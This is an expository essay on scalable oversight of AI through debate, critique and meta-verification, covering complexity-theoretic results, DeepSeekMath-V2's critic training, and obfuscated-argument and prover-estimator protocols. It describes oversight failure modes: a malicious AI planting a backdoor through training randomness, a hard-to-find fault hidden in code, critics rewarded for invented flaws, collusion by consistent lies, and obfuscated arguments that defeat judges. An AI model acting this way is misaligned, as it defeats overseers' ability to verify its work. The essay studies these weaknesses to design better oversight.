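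Extra rounds could not reduce this by much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if the result can depend on all n input bits, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits in any debate. If a judge reads m bits and chooses each based on the earlier ones, there are fewer than 2ᵐ positions the judge might read, and these must include every input bit.

The 23 bits count only what the judge reads. Alice still writes more than a million values, and the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that everyone knows the circuit and agrees that it computes the right thing. If a circuit adds up the wrong column of a spreadsheet, every gate can be correct and the user still gets a wrong answer. In a written argument, the answerer chooses the steps, so a critic must be able to attack premises and gaps as well as individual inferences. The steps must also be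 small, because a judge cannot check "the rest follows by standard methods" as easily as one OR gate.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Supporters of AI critics often appeal to the broader principle that work is easier to evaluate than to produce. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended this principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argues that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play, that buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and that employers judge a person's work in far less time than the work took.

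Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet review committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them. Two committees can also agree on a wrong decision.

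In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, alignment researcher John Wentworth says he believes that Paul Christiano, a co-author of *AI safety via debate*, considers solutions generally easy to verify, which would make delegation viable in a deep, general sense. Wentworth disagrees, using ordinary goods in his house as examples. A buyer can easily check a refrigerator's price and size, but a non-expert may not know what to ask about other properties that matter. Leike concedes that nutritional supplements pose a similar problem, because buyers cannot measure the ingredients without a laboratory and low-quality products often flood the market.

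The general principle that checking is easier than producing has clear counterexamples. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Leike's own exceptions include signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate, and a hashed picture of a dog, which looks like any other scrambled data.

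In these cases the producer can choose what to make, but the checker must handle whatever arrives. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) makes this point about formal languages, where a parser must handle the sentence it receives. It adds that generating a sentence under tight constraints can be as hard as parsing one, or harder. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), producing an answer gets easier as the share of acceptable answers grows, because the producer needs only one, while a checker must also classify borderline cases. But checking can be easy even when there are many acceptable answers. For example, there are infinitely many odd numbers, and the last digit is enough to recognise one.

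Some of the counterexamples disappear if the producer must supply evidence. Anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm that 8051 is a product of two primes. A judge can also reject any program that lacks a checkable proof that it stops. The usefulness of this requirement depends largely on whether the judge can do without work that is hard to check. The producer of a short program can write a clearer one, but a new economic policy may have no easily checked alternative.

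Saunders and colleagues list "Evaluation is not always easier than generation" among the limitations of their work. Their example is a plan to solve climate change. Evaluating it may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change. A critic might object in one sentence that a carbon tax would drive industry abroad, but the judge may find that objection as hard to assess as the plan.

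Leike cites the common belief that P and NP differ as support for his principle, but proving that they differ would not settle the dispute. The proof would show only that some questions with easily checked "yes" answers are hard to solve. It would imply nothing about questions that are hard to check, which may include whether a climate policy is wise.

P versus NP is also a question about the worst case. If the classes differ, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some inputs of an NP-complete problem, but those inputs may never come up in practice. Even if P equals NP, the algorithms could still be too slow to make finding solutions practical. *The Future of Facts* (2026) calls generating a solution "provably harder" than checking one for many problems, but nobody has proved this for problems in NP. It does usefully distinguish this computational gap from other gaps described by the same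 term. For instance, people find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it because of how memory works.

Experiments with language models are more relevant to practice, but they can also mislead. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved very difficult mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right, with exceptions on a few problems. The paper presents this as grounds for some optimism that verifiers need not be as strong as the models they check. However, if 60% of a model's steps were right, it could judge 60% correctly by approving every step without reading it. A higher score for judging therefore shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving everything.

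Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team had devoted much of its 2025 scalable-oversight research to "hard fuzzy tasks" but made little progress. The team didn't know why, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had reliable labels for did not benefit from reasoning. That leaves open whether critiques would help on harder ones.

Critique protocols rely on a weaker assumption than the general principle, since the judge only has to evaluate the critique. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* uses the same example as Saunders and colleagues, that a bug is easier to confirm than to find. A real bug that a competent judge could not confirm, even with the critic's explanation, would be evidence against this assumption, but the difficulty of certifying that a program has no bugs is not.

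Some bugs may go unnoticed because people tend not to recognise a flaw they cannot confirm. In software, a critic can often prove that a vulnerability is real by exploiting it in a test. But Leike notes that it may be unsafe to run code that could contain a trojan, and that rewriting such code could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. He also describes a malicious AI that plants a backdoor in another model by controlling only the randomness used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss the flaw. Even if a critic points to the line that sets the random numbers, the reviewer has to learn why such an ordinary-looking line is dangerous before they can judge the critique.

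## Adding rounds: from one critique to debate

A judge who cannot tell whether a critique is right can have another model challenge it. Suppose a critic claims that the line of code setting the random numbers plants a backdoor. A second model might reply that a later line replaces those numbers before training starts, and the judge can check this by reading that line.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. One model, Alice, recommends Alaska. Her opponent, Bob, names Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could have given a confident verdict after each statement, and each new statement would have reversed it. Under their rules, the debate therefore continues even if the judge feels ready to decide,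 and ends when one side gives up because it estimates that another statement is unlikely to change the judge's mind.

### One quantifier per statement

Each extra statement adds a quantifier to the formula for the protocol, "there is" if the statement is from Alice, who wants the verdict "yes", and "for all" if it is from Bob. In the evacuation example from the previous section, a plan p might specify where to keep boats and buses. We write W(p, e, r) = 1 if the judge finds that response r deals with event e under plan p.

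| Statements | Question | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does this response deal with this flood? | W(p, e, r) = 1 | P |
| 1 | Does any response deal with this flood? | ∃r W(p, e, r) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | Is there a plan with one fixed response that deals with every event? | ∃(p, r) ∀e W(p, e, r) = 1 | Σ2P |
| 3 | Is there a plan that leaves some good response to every event? | ∃p ∀e ∃r W(p, e, r) = 1 | Σ3P |

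With two statements, Alice must commit to a response before Bob names the event. A third statement lets her choose her response afterward, so she can answer a flood with boats and a fire with buses.

A longer debate can settle every question that a shorter one can, because the judge may ignore the extra statements. If the number of statements is fixed at n, the questions that debate can settle make up ΣnP, level n of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle the questions in PSPACE, the class that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Irving and colleagues' examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the result of simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps.

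They prove that for every question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. They take the main step from a textbook, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch the idea. An algorithm with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ memory states. If it stops, it stops within 2ᵐ steps, because returning to an earlier state would make it loop forever. Suppose Alice claims that the algorithm ends with "yes". She writes down the memory state halfway through the run, and Bob says which half is wrong. Alice then gives the state halfway through that half, and so on. After at most m halvings, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

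If Alice's claim is true, she can give the true state every time, and Bob never finds a false half. If her claim is false, at least one half must be false whatever state she writes, since two correct halves would make the whole run correct. An algorithm with 100 bits of memory can run for about 10³⁰ steps, but 100 halvings are enough to narrow the run to a single step. Debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because an algorithm can work out the winner by exploring the possible debates one at a time and reusing the same memory.

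The halving argument works only if each step of the process has just one possible outcome. Irving and colleagues warn that if the steps involve chance, Alice could choose random outcomes that make each step look plausible but lead to an extremely unlikely final result.

### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues also apply halving to the number of primes in a range. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. There are 82,025, but Alice says 82,026. The debate then goes like this:

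1. Alice splits the range into two halves and states how many primes each contains.
2. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her count for the whole range.
3. Bob picks the half whose count he disputes, and Alice splits that half in the same way.
4. When only one number is left, the judge tests whether it is prime.

The table shows part of one such debate, in which Alice always puts her error in the upper half.

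| Halvings so far | Disputed range | True count | Alice's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1,048,575 | 82,025 | 82,026 |
| 1 | 524,288 to 1,048,575 | 38,635 | 38,636 |
| 18 | 1,048,572 to 1,048,575 | 1 | 2 |
| 19 | 1,048,574 to 1,048,575 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0 | 1 |

Alice has now claimed that 1,048,575 is prime. It ends in 5, so the judge rules against her. She could have split her error differently, for example by overstating the count for one half by five and understating the other by four, but if the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. If she had given the true total and true counts throughout, Bob would have found nothing to dispute.

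The judge does 20 additions and one primality test. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the judge does only 200 additions and one test. The debaters have to do much more computation, because Bob has to know which half is wrong. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for numbers of n binary digits, which is about a thousand steps for n = 20 and about 10³⁰ for n = 200.

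It would take about ten halvings to narrow a dispute over a false count of complaints among 1,000 customer comments to a single comment. Irving and colleagues note that the judge must be able to understand what each subset contains. This is easy when the subsets are comments 1 to 500 and 501 to 1,000, but harder when a debater divides the comments by tone.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

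Bob's choices in the prime debate could lead to any of 1,048,576 numbers, and the judge sees only one of them tested. The test shows directly whether that number is prime, but it is evidence about the total only if Bob would have led the judge to an error if there were one.

Irving and colleagues compare debate to a game of Go. The best first move depends on the whole tree of possible games, but one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good. An amateur who can't judge the moves can still count the score at the end.

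Now suppose Bob makes a mistake at the first halving and disputes the lower half, where Alice's count of 43,390 is correct. Alice can then answer truthfully until the final test, which confirms her claim, and she wins with a false total. If Bob has an independent 95% chance of picking the right half at each step, he gets all 20 choices right only about 36% of the time. At 99%, this rises to about 82%. An honest Alice can also lose if she gives the correct total but miscounts one half, because Bob can use that mistake to win. So the verdict is reliable only if the side that is right makes almost no mistakes.

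Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to optimal play would still try to be honest and would only miss some arguments. They call this hope "far from a solid argument". They also worry that training could cycle. Once both models are honest, they might forget how to expose lies, and one could then start lying and win for a while.

One line of argument can stand for a whole tree only if refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. In competitive human debate, by contrast, debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered. Judges may find the rule for AI debate unnatural. If Bob makes a moving point and a weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the moving one may still sway the judge. The rule also works badly when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters then state how confident they are in each point,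 so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it has overstated it.

Some questions need more rounds than the debate allows. The judge should then reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can defend the admission. For example, Alice might say that a board game can't be settled in 100 moves. She and Bob then play 100 moves, with Bob trying to win and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins, he has shown that the question could be settled.

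### Trusting an assistant or letting an opponent object

In recursive reward modelling, the judge can ask a trained assistant, "Does this program fail on some list?" If the answer is "yes" and names the list 3, 1, 3, the judge can check it by running the program on that list. If the answer is "no", the judge has no list to test and must trust the assistant.

In a debate, Alice can say "no" in the assistant's place, and Bob then tries to name a list on which the program fails. This also shows why the two methods reach the same level of the hierarchy. Suppose the judge would have asked the assistant ten questions, some depending on earlier answers. Alice instead writes down all ten questions and answers, with a certificate for each "yes". Bob can challenge any "no" he considers false by supplying the certificate that Alice should have given. The judge then checks all the certificates, so two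 statements replace ten consultations.

The methods differ in what the judge has to trust. With an assistant, the judge must trust that training has made its "no" truthful. This is hard to achieve if raters cannot find the failing list themselves, because they will rate a false "no" the same as a true one. With an opponent, the judge must trust that Bob can find the list and has a reason to show it, which the zero-sum reward provides. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models when both seem honest, but noticed that the two could then collude by telling consistent lies.

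Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In amplification, a person breaks a question into smaller ones, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The model may break up the smaller questions in the same way. If this can continue to polynomial depth, amplification also reaches PSPACE. But it needs someone who can think of useful smaller questions, and it can take more levels. Finding the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing them in pairs takes about ten levels. A debate needs only two statements, because Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if it exists. Irving and colleagues add that amplification loses this disadvantage if developers train a model to ask the questions that best expose inconsistent answers.

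### What a higher level does and does not mean

Each level up allows the formula one more switch between "there is" and "for all". This may not let the judge settle more questions, because nobody has proved that the levels differ. If two neighbouring levels were equal, every level above them would be equal to them too. Even P and PSPACE might be the same class. Most theorists expect the levels to differ. Irving and colleagues write that the class for counting problems is strictly smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved that either.

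Like P and NP, these classes describe the hardest cases. Three statements can settle any question in Σ3P under optimal play, but a particular question about an evacuation may need only one statement, for instance that the town has no boats and its only road floods every spring.

An extra round helps only if the reply could change a correct judge's verdict. If a critic gives the list 3, 1, 3 and the sorting program returns 1, 3, the programmer has no useful reply, because the judge has already seen the program fail. The same is true if the critic gives a shorter delivery route and the judge has added up its distances. A reply can help if the critique depends on something the judge hasn't seen, such as the line that replaces the random numbers or the ferry that replaces the bridge.

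A polynomial number of statements can also be far too many for a person. A debate about a 1,000-word question might have 1,000², or a million, statements.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) addressed that problem by measuring how many bits the judge must read. Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {f : a debate decides f with a judge who reads O(log n) bits}.

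Here f is a yes-or-no question about inputs of n bits, and O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n. The suffix "/poly" means that the algorithm also receives an advice string of polynomial length that is the same for all inputs of length n. PSPACE/poly is the class of questions that debates of polynomial length can decide when the judge runs in polynomial time and receives such advice. The theorem therefore implies that if a debate of this kind can settle a question, so can one in which the judge reads very little.

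In that debate, Alice and Bob first hold the original one. For each input length, a Boolean circuit with a polynomial number of gates, m, can carry out the judge's check. Alice and Bob then debate this circuit as in the previous section, so the judge doesn't have to run the check. The judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, or k log₂ n + 3 if m = nᵏ.

For the other direction, suppose a judge reads at most a log₂ n bits. By the same count as in the lower bound, there are fewer than nᵃ positions the judge might ever read. The debaters can skip any round that contains none of them. Later statements may depend on a skipped round, but an honest debater can imagine any reply there and continue as if the opponent had made it. The shortened debate has polynomial length, and the judge can look up what to read next and who has won in a table of polynomial size, which is the advice.

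In this construction, the judge reads more bits when the original check is harder, but still very few. For an input of n = one million bits, the judge reads about 43 bits if the check takes n² gates and about 63 if it takes n³. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that verification takes only around 20 queries for an input of this size, "regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. That figure is too low, because 20 is only their lower bound, log₂ of a million.

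The theorem puts no such limit on the debaters' work. For a million input bits and a check with n² gates, Alice has to write down 10¹² values. Before that, both debaters must play the original debate optimally. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that optimal play in the 2018 protocol may require an honest debater to simulate exponentially many steps.

The construction also needs a known circuit for the judge's check, and nobody has one for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge must read when the check includes human verdicts, or when the judge is an opaque language model. They also ask whether the judge could read as little in debates between real language models as the theorem predicts.

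### Critics of critics in mathematical training

Developers already train models to check other models' critiques of mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. A critic, which the paper calls a verifier, reads each proof, lists its flaws and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

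At first, training rewarded the critic for agreeing with human experts' scores. If the experts gave a proof the score s and the critic gave it s′, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, provided the critic used the required format. A critic that correctly gave a bad proof a score of 0 could therefore receive the full reward even if it invented the flaw it used to justify the score.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a "meta-verifier", a model that checks whether the flaws in a critique exist and justify the score. Mathematical experts rated a set of critiques, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. The critic's reward then became

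R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the three parts are multiplied, a critic with the right score and an invented flaw now gets nothing if the meta-verifier rates its critique 0.

The average quality rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. The rise is weak evidence that the critiques improved, because the meta-verifier that rated them also supplied the critic's reward. A critic that had only learned what the meta-verifier rates highly would show the same rise.

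Shao and colleagues also used critiques of critiques to label new proofs, and in the last two rounds of training this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. For each proof, the critic wrote several independent analyses, and the meta-verifier checked each reported flaw several times and decided by majority. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw survived, the proof received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. However, a score of 1 means only that the critic found no flaw that the meta-verifier accepted. If the critic always misses a certain kind of error, the procedure will label proofs with that error as correct and then train the next critic on those labels.

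Shao and colleagues also reward the model that writes the proofs for criticising them accurately. The proof counts for 76% of the reward and the model's assessment of it for 24%. A model that submits a worthless proof can get a reward of 0.24 if it explains the flaw accurately, but it gets nothing if it calls the proof perfect. Without this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws in them.

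For the hardest problems, the model wrote and revised many proofs until one passed 64 separate analyses or the search reached its limit. Experts then graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses. This is some evidence that a contest proof is more likely to be correct when a well-trained critic repeatedly finds no errors in it, but it doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

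Li and colleagues call this training "debate-like". The statements come in the same order as in a debate: a proof, a critique, and a critique of the critique. However, the meta-verifier is trained to agree with experts and is not rewarded for defeating the critic, so it is closer to the trained assistant in recursive reward modelling than to a debater. No opponent challenges it when it wrongly approves a critique.

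Later systems have used the same idea. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a general-purpose model trained with these techniques reached the gold-medal thresholds of the 2025 International and China Mathematical Olympiads. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the method to images, with a meta-verifier that checks whether the critic has pointed to a real fault. With separate training objectives, the critic learned substantially better by drawing a box around the fault than by describing it in words. A box is also easier to check because it marks exactly where the meta-verifier should look.

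In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether checking critiques improves verdicts. They trained one critic only on whether it accepted or rejected a proof correctly, and another also on the quality of its reasons. On 94 new proofs, the second critic rejected 72.1% of the invalid ones, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted nearly the same share of valid ones. This is better evidence than the meta-verifier's own ratings because they compared the critics' verdicts with those of experts, but the gain amounts to fewer than five proofs.

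Their meta-verifier also had an easier task than DeepSeek's because it could compare each critique with an expert's analysis of the same proof. With that help, it agreed with human assessments of critiques 96.7% of the time. The meta-verifier was gpt-oss-120b, which was among the weakest models at finding flaws unaided.

Kong and colleagues also had leading models judge 888 proofs and found many correct rejections with bad reasons. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it gave reasons that matched the experts' analysis for only 55.1% of the invalid proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a faulty or incomplete critique. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it treated something harmless, such as a customary omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error.

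## Can the critic find the flaw?

A model that rejects an invalid proof for the wrong reason reaches the right verdict but gives the judge no real flaw to confirm. This case doesn't arise in the interactive proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the prover has unlimited computing power and finds a certificate whenever one exists. An AI critic has limited computing power, so it may miss a critique that the judge would have accepted, and the judge then fails to reject the flawed answer.

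### A fault that is easy to check and hard to find

Suppose a sorting program contains a 600-digit number N, the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. Before sorting, the program tests whether the first entry in the list is greater than 1, smaller than N and a divisor of N. If it is, the program returns the list unchanged. Otherwise it sorts correctly.

The judge can confirm the flaw by running the program once on any unsorted list that begins with one of the two primes. To find such a list, the critic has to factor N, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that on an ordinary computer. Trying random lists would almost certainly fail, because the chance that a random 300-digit number is one of the two primes is below 1 in 10²⁹⁹.

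The formula ∃c V(q, a, c) = 1 is true here, so an all-powerful critic would win. But a real critic that can offer only test lists will lose, and training will reward the faulty program as if it were correct. The model that wrote the program has a much easier job, because it can pick two primes, multiply them and plant the fault in seconds.

The critic can also object by pointing to the line that tests for divisors and showing that N is not prime, which fast primality tests can establish without revealing a factor. From these two facts the judge can infer that a failing list exists. This works only if the judge accepts that kind of argument, and a judge who only runs test lists will almost certainly never see the fault. A more careful attacker could also hide the divisor test in complicated code, which the critic would have to understand before it could object.

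### Deciding that a flaw exists and producing the evidence

Theorists distinguish the decision problem of determining whether a certificate exists from the search problem of finding one. In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1992) studied whether a fast method for the decision problem always yields a fast method for the search problem.

For 3-SAT and the other NP-complete problems it does, which Bellare and Goldwasser count among the best-known facts in the theory of computation. A course handout from the University of Toronto calls such problems self-reducible. Suppose a procedure can always tell whether a logical formula is solvable. One can then find a solution as follows:

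1. Ask whether the whole formula is solvable, and stop if it isn't.
2. Set the first variable to "true" and ask whether the rest is still solvable. If not, change the variable to "false".
3. Do the same for every other variable in turn.

A formula with 100 variables needs 101 questions, although there are about 10³⁰ ways to assign the values.

A critic could use the same trick on the sorting program. It could first check whether the program fails on any list, then whether it fails on a list whose first entry is below 10²⁹⁹, and keep halving the range. About 1,000 such checks would find the smaller prime. But the primality test can do only the first check. It shows that N has a divisor but not where the divisor lies, so the narrower checks are as hard as factoring. A model that can tell that an answer is flawed can find the flaw this way only if it can also do the narrower checks reliably.

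Bellare and Goldwasser constructed an NP question for which search does not reduce to decision. Their proof assumes that nondeterministic machines can solve more problems than deterministic ones in double-exponential time, an assumption related to the belief that P and NP differ. Under similar assumptions, they also present NP questions for which it is harder to prove a "yes" interactively than to decide it. For such a question, a critic could know that the answer is flawed and still lack the computing power to convince a judge, even in a long exchange. Bellare and Goldwasser designed these questions to prove their results, so the results don't show how often real critics will face one.

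### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

Saunders and colleagues tried to measure the difference between detecting and explaining in language models. They trained a single model both to judge answers and to write critiques, so that whatever it had learned about mistakes would be available for both tasks. They then took pairs of answers to the same question and had the model help to choose the better one in two ways:

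- As a discriminator, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower score won.
- As a critic, the model wrote a critique of each answer. A person rated whether the critiques were valid and how severe the flaws were, and the answer with the milder critique won.

If choosing answers with the discriminator gives better results than choosing them with the critiques, the model has some information about quality that its critiques don't convey. Saunders and colleagues call the difference the discriminator-critique gap. The scale is narrow, because when the chosen answer is compared with an ordinary one, choosing randomly between two answers wins 50% of the time and choosing perfectly wins at most 75%.

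The discriminator did better on summaries and 3-SAT, while the critiques did better on addition and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap between the two stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. On most of the artificial tasks it may have shrunk as models improved, but on RACE it grew. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task, and they were unsure whether anyone could close it in general.

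The 3-SAT result is odd because the critic only has to check the clauses one by one and name a false one. A gap on this task therefore suggests that the model had not learned to search properly. More training might fix that, but no amount of training is known to make factoring feasible.

A positive gap can also arise when the model hasn't detected a flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that the discriminator might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller makes many mistakes, which would widen the measured gap. The critic, unlike the discriminator, can offer low-confidence critiques because a person will reject the bad ones, and this narrows the gap. Nobody knows the size of either effect.

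These measurements are now mainly of historical interest. The models of 2022 learned only by imitating human examples, so they were unlikely to write critiques that no labeller would have written. Developers have since trained critics with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for mathematical proofs. The nearest figure for a recent model comes from Kong and colleagues' results, in which GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict about 18 percentage points more often than it gave the right reason. This gap is easier to interpret than a choice between two answers because it compares verdicts and reasons on the same proofs. Even so, some of the rejections without a good reason may have been due to luck or a general tendency to reject proofs.

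### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can exploit this weakness. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with people as debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

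*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses prime numbers as an example. Suppose Alice falsely claims that 8051 is prime. If it had a divisor other than 1 and itself, the smallest would be at most 89, because 90² is more than 8051. Alice splits the numbers from 2 to 89 into eight blocks of eleven and claims that no block contains a divisor. Only her claim about the last block, 79 to 89, is false, because 83 divides 8051. Bob picks that block, Alice has to split it further, and they repeat this until the judge only has to divide 8051 by 83.

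Now suppose Alice makes the same argument about the 600-digit number N from the sorting program. She splits the numbers to rule out, from 2 to about 10³⁰⁰, into ten blocks. Bob runs a primality test and learns that N isn't prime, so he knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false. To tell which one, he would have to factor N. He can't, so he has to guess correctly in each of about 300 rounds. If he ever picks a true claim, everything Alice needs to say from then on is true, and she wins.

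Alice doesn't need to be cleverer than Bob to do this. She may have no idea where the divisor is either.

In this example the judge could also run the primality test and ignore the debate, but most disputes have no such test. Suppose Alice presents a 200-page analysis showing that a chemical plant is safe, and Bob has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. He can say there must be an error somewhere, but the judge can't accept this as a critique, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct analysis. If the judge rules for Alice whenever Bob fails to locate an error, obfuscated arguments will win, but ruling for Bob in those cases would make long correct arguments lose.

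The theorem of Irving and colleagues still holds, since its Bob can factor any number, but this problem limits what it implies for real models. Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might seriously limit both debate and amplification. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that obfuscation arose naturally in their experiments, and suggests that debates may therefore tend towards it. However, those experiments used human debaters, and trained models might behave differently.

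Theorists have since designed three protocols under which an honest debater with limited computing power can win. Each avoids the problem by rejecting some kind of argument.

### First reply: write out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires Alice to write out her whole argument. The debaters and the judge first agree on a procedure for answering the question. The procedure can be written in ordinary language, and some of its steps can require a human judgement. As in the debate about a Boolean circuit, Alice then records the result of every step, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes.

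Unlike the circuit debate, this protocol also limits the debaters' work. If the procedure takes T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements is the same for any T. Bob finds Alice's error by carrying out the procedure himself and looking for the first entry where his record differs from hers. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

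Suppose the agreed procedure for N is a primality test. Alice can claim that N is prime only by misreporting a step, and Bob will find that step. If the procedure is instead to try every divisor, the record would have about 10³⁰⁰ entries, too many for anyone to write. The protocol therefore rules out arguments that are too long to write down, which prevents Alice from using them to obfuscate.

Answering every plausible criticism in advance takes a lot of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a piece of software. The model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. An argument that relies on intuition, or on a pattern learned from millions of examples, may be impossible to write out in that much detail.

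The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately. A real person judges only the disputed step, and the debaters predict the other judgements from what they have learned about people. If a contract requires 5,000 judgements and Bob predicts each one with 99.9% accuracy, he will get about five wrong and may then challenge a correct step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether approximate predictions would be good enough, although one of its protocols allows for human judgements that vary at random.

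For NP questions, the theorem assumes that the honest debater already has the certificate. If Bob wants to prove that the sorting program fails on some list, he must supply that list. The protocol lets the judge verify a long check of the certificate with little work, but it doesn't help Bob find the certificate.

### Second reply: estimate where the error might be

In prover-estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A round goes like this:

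1. Alice splits the disputed claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true, and how likely each combination is.
3. Alice picks a claim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves on to that claim, and Alice splits it in turn.

Alice gains if Bob's later estimates show that she was right about the direction, and loses if they show she was wrong. The amount she gains or loses depends on how far off Bob was. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

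Bob knows that one of the ten claims about N is false but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. Suppose Alice picks a block and says that 90% is too low, and that a person could check this block directly. She gains 10 points if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 90 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know more than Bob about where the divisor is.

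The method has a weakness. Suppose Alice honestly argues that another 600-digit number is prime, again in ten blocks, and a dishonest Bob denies it. He can give the same estimates as before. Alice is now right every time she says that 90% is too low, but she gains only 10 points. If she splits the block into ten again, Bob can divide his doubt among the parts so that each estimate is off by only one point. After six rounds his estimates are off by one part in a million, and it would take about a million debates to tell an honest Alice from a liar.

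An honest Alice does better with an argument that still holds despite a single error. In the earlier example, a research claim counts as justified if most of 99 papers support it. Suppose 66 do. To deny the majority, Bob has to claim that at least 17 of those 66 don't. However he spreads that doubt across the 66 papers, his estimate for at least one of them must be off by at least 17/66, or about 26 percentage points, and Alice can pick that paper.

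The paper calls this property stability. Suppose the probability of misjudging each smaller claim is at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability of a wrong conclusion is at most ρε, however the errors are combined. A lower ρ is better. It is 10 for the ten blocks and about 3.9 for the 66 papers. Alice might achieve a low ρ for software by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the code probably works even if Bob doubts any one of them.

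Only an honest Alice needs a stable argument. If Alice's argument is false, Bob can win on average whether or not it is stable. The protocol errs toward rejection, since it will reject a true claim if Alice can find only unstable arguments for it. An honest Alice must also be able to answer every smaller question that could come up in the debate.

The main theorem bounds Alice's expected reward in a debate that splits claims d times. An honest Alice with a ρ-stable argument gets at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. An Alice who is right about a fraction p of the questions gets at most p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η against a suitable Bob, who can make η smaller by computing more. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest Alice's minimum is 1/4,096, so Bob has to keep η well below that, or lying may get Alice as much reward as honesty.

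This can take a lot of computation. In the theorem, Bob's computation grows with q × 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of claims in each split. The factor q × 2^(3q) is about 160,000 for five claims and about 10 billion for ten. For 99 papers it is about 10⁹¹, so Alice would have to arrange them in small groups. The paper's description of Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's is true only if q and ρᵈ are small. These figures are upper bounds, and a trained model might need much less computation.

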